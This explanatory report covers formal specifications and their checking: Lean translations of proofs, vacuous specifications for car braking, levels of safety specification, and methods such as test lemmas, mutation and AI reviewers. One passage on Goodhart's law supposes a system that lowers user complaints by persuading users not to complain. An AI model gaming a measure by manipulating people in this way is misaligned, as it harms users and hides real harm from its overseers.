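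Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the written proof limits the size of a function using four additional derivatives, while the Lean version needs five and so proves less. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem. These differences matter to readers who want to understand the argument, but not to a car maker who relies only on the checked theorem.

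Default values can make a specification accept behaviour it was meant to rule out. Lean's `sInf` function returns the smallest number in a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Suppose a specification uses `sInf` to define n as the first whole second at which a car is standing still, and requires the car to travel less than the distance to an obstacle in n seconds. If the car never stops, the set is empty and n is 0. The car travels 0 metres in 0 seconds, so a car that never stops meets the specification.

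Bastounis and colleagues use such definitions to prove a general limit. They define a number as the smallest n for which a polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, where the equation has whole-number coefficients and at least nine unknowns besides n. Some equations have a solution for every n, so the definition picks out no number. No program can always identify these equations, even with an oracle that determines whether any given program eventually stops, which no program can always do by itself. More complicated definitions make the problem harder without limit. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no AI can always either translate a text faithfully or recognise that it has no faithful translation.

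This limit applies only to a translator that must always answer. A translator can instead return "unknown" or add the condition "if such an n exists" to the statement. People can also settle particular cases, just as engineers can prove that a particular program stops.

### From "stays in its lane" to "does no harm"

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications, as they do world models, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column applies their eight levels to a car.

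| Level | Specification | Example for a car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Engineers drive the car and never write down what counts as safe |
| 1 | The judgment of a group of people | A panel watches recorded drives and rates them |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | A language model decides whether the car "drove considerately" |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | The car stops before any reported obstacle |
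| 4 | Logical formulas that use neural networks for some concepts | The car never touches a pedestrian, and a network decides what a pedestrian is |
| 5 | Formulas that AI composes and people fully check | AI drafts a formal traffic code, and experts check every rule |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety | Engineers formalise everything that safe driving involves |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | The car also knows when a passenger would rather be late than frightened |

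The requirement "the car stays in its lane" belongs at Level 3 because it concerns a few quantities that engineers can measure. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 1.9 metres wide, a car driving parallel to the lane stays inside it as long as its centre is within 0.8 metres of the lane's centre. Two readers will agree on whether a given position satisfies this condition, but they may disagree about whether the car should leave its lane to avoid a child. In their driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook" that orders the rules, so engineers can rank avoiding a collision above staying in the lane.

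"Harm" is much harder to formalise. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases, so even with all the facts there may be no agreed answer for the specification to match.

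A specification can use a proxy that is easier to measure than harm, such as the number of user complaints. Under ordinary conditions, fewer complaints may well mean less harm. But a system that tries to minimise complaints could do so by persuading users not to complain. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A more capable system will find more ways to improve the proxy without reducing harm, so its specification has to be more accurate.

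When a specification is learned from human behaviour, even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data fit many possible goals, and people usually can't interpret the result. A Level 4 specification is also partly uninterpretable, since nobody can read the network that recognises pedestrians as they would read a formula.

Sometimes engineers can avoid a vague concept by specifying the whole system instead of its parts. They have no formula for which camera images show a pedestrian, but they can express "the car touches nobody" as a condition on the positions of the car and the people around it. The world model then has to connect those positions with what the cameras record. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend starting with tasks whose specifications are simple, such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

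### Ways to review a specification

At Level 3, reviewers can compare the formula with what they want. Several methods can help, though each misses some mistakes.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short statements over a shared library | Mistakes in new definitions, by keeping them few | Unstated conventions, such as whether 0 counts | Building the library |
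| Test lemmas | Definitions that give wrong results in known cases | Cases nobody thought of | A small proof for each test |
| Running the specification | Wrong verdicts on sample inputs | Inputs nobody tried | Deciding the right verdict for each sample |
| Mutation | Specifications that accept faulty programs | Misunderstandings that the program shares | Many verifier runs; sorting out false alarms |
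| Two formalisations, proved equivalent | Slips by one author | Misunderstandings that both authors share | A second specification and a proof |
| Adversarial AI reviewers | Loopholes and edge cases that people overlook | Blind spots of the models | Computing time; people to judge the findings |

*OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. It rates the risk of formalising these conjectures wrongly as relatively low, because they mostly use simple operations rather than long chains of definitions. Statements in advanced subjects are harder to formalise correctly. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months formalising the main theorems of 50 papers by hand, without their proofs. They used Mathlib's definitions wherever possible, but the papers sometimes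 relied on unstated conventions. For example, "solution" of an equation can have several meanings, and a paper doesn't always specify which one it uses.

It also helps if people write the statement before anyone has a proof to defend. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a public collection of problems in Lean, and OpenAI took its formal Navier–Stokes statement from that collection with only minor technical changes.

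**Test lemmas.** Contributors to that collection add small theorems to show that a new definition behaves as expected. These tests and other basic facts about definitions make up 36% of its statements (2,752 of 7,559). For the braking specification, one test could state that the braking distance at 20 metres per second is 29 metres. Another, which would have exposed the vacuous theorem, could state that a network that never brakes fails the specification.

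**Running the specification.** If a computer can evaluate a specification, engineers can give it sample inputs and outputs and check whether it accepts and rejects the ones they expect. *DafnyCert* (2026), which presents a tool for the programming language Dafny, cites a project that tests AI-written specifications against cases written by people. The tool generates its own test inputs from the precondition, so it would have none for the vacuous braking theorem. When a verifier can't show that a specification is strong enough, either the specification is weak or the verifier failed to find the proof, so DafnyCert looks separately for evidence of weakness.

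**Mutation.** *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) describes a tool that tests specifications by slightly changing verified programs and rerunning the verifier, much as Fonseca and colleagues tested IronFleet's. Amaral ran the tool on 794 Dafny programs and found five weak specifications by examining some of the undetected changes by hand. Some undetected changes are false alarms because they don't affect what the program does. Engineers can also change the specification itself, for instance from "at most" to "less than", and check whether their tests detect the change.

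Two engineers can formalise the same requirement separately and then try to prove that their versions agree. One could require braking when d is at most the braking distance, while the other requires it whenever a car that didn't brake now would be unable to stop in time. A mistake in either version will normally block the proof. With the faulty subtraction, for example, the versions would disagree at 20 metres per second and 25 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could search for such cases. But Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that people who work separately still make some of the same mistakes, and two engineers who both misread a requirement could prove their versions equivalent.

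**Adversarial AI reviewers.** The best evidence that AI reviewers can catch errors in specifications comes from Browning and colleagues. After people had reviewed all 50 statements, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for subtle errors, including by testing special cases and searching for easy proofs or disproofs. In 11 formalisations, the models found mistakes that the human reviewers had missed. In another seven cases, they found that the published theorem was false without an unstated assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem gives a multiple of log ℓ as the upper limit of a positive quantity, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log ℓ is then 0. Browning and colleagues judged the findings themselves and corrected the statements before publishing them. By October 2026, nobody had reported another mistake.

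*OpenFrontiers* (2026) uses two AI reviewers. One compares each clause with the source, and the other tries to prove or refute the statement through a loophole. After repairs to 22 of the 200 statements, neither reviewer found a serious problem, although 61 statements still had minor ones. These verdicts are weaker evidence than those of Browning and colleagues because they come from the reviewers whose reliability is in question. In the equidistribution project, several AI reviews of the written proofs had missed gaps that formalisation later revealed.

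Bastounis and colleagues describe a worse failure. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. The project reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, examined the formalised statements and could not find one without a fatal error.
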